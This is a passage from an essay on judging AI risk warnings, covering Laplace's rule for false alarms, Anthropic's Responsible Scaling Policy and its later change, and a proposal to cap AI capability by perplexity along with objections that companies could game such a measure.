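A run of false alarms lowers *q*, but not to zero. By a rule of thumb from Pierre-Simon Laplace, after nine false alarms and no real ones, the tenth has a 1 in 11 chance of being real, or about 9%. If ignoring a real danger would be a hundred times worse than preparing for it, preparing is still clearly the better choice. If the response is halting all AI research, C is far higher, and a 9% chance may not justify it.

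Laplace's rule treats all the alarms as alike, even though they concern systems with different abilities. GPT-2 was harmless because it could do very little, which is almost no evidence about a model that proves theorems or breaks into company networks. The past record is good evidence about the people who sound alarms, but much weaker evidence about the effects of new machines.

Whether calm is justified also depends on the decision. A family that keeps its savings plan and sends its children to school is probably acting sensibly on present evidence. A government that puts off planning for a breach of its banking system because employment figures look ordinary is making a mistake, since Jones's argument implies that those figures would look ordinary whether or not a breach was likely.

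### Limits written down in advance

One remedy is to decide what would count as a warning, and how to respond to it, before anyone is under pressure to explain it away. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to do a version of this by turning their system for testing AI agents into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think reaching such a threshold is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so what happened after agents reached one would also test their own view.

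AI companies have also written thresholds meant to bind their own conduct. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became capable enough to need safeguards it didn't yet have. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on.

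If rivals are three months behind, a pause by one company delays the dangerous capability by three months at most, and leaves the lead with firms that may be less careful. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is needed most when the company has a lot to lose by stopping. If a company can rewrite its threshold, the threshold is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and deserves about as much weight as other forecasts made years ahead.

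An agreement among companies would deal with the objection about competitors. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If qᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over N words

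perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ].

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Companies can calculate perplexity with little computation at any stage of training, so a limit could apply before anyone released the model.

But perplexity is a poor measure of how far a machine exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, though those models could do very few of the jobs people do. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy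 to game. A company at its limit could stop improving text prediction and use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting words.

Chess was an unreliable proxy because a narrow machine could score well on it. A test used as a speed limit has the opposite weakness, because companies will want capable machines to score badly. Using several measures would make cheating harder, but the companies would then have to agree on how much each one counts, and as Gregory Lewis pointed out, capability has no natural scale they could use to decide.
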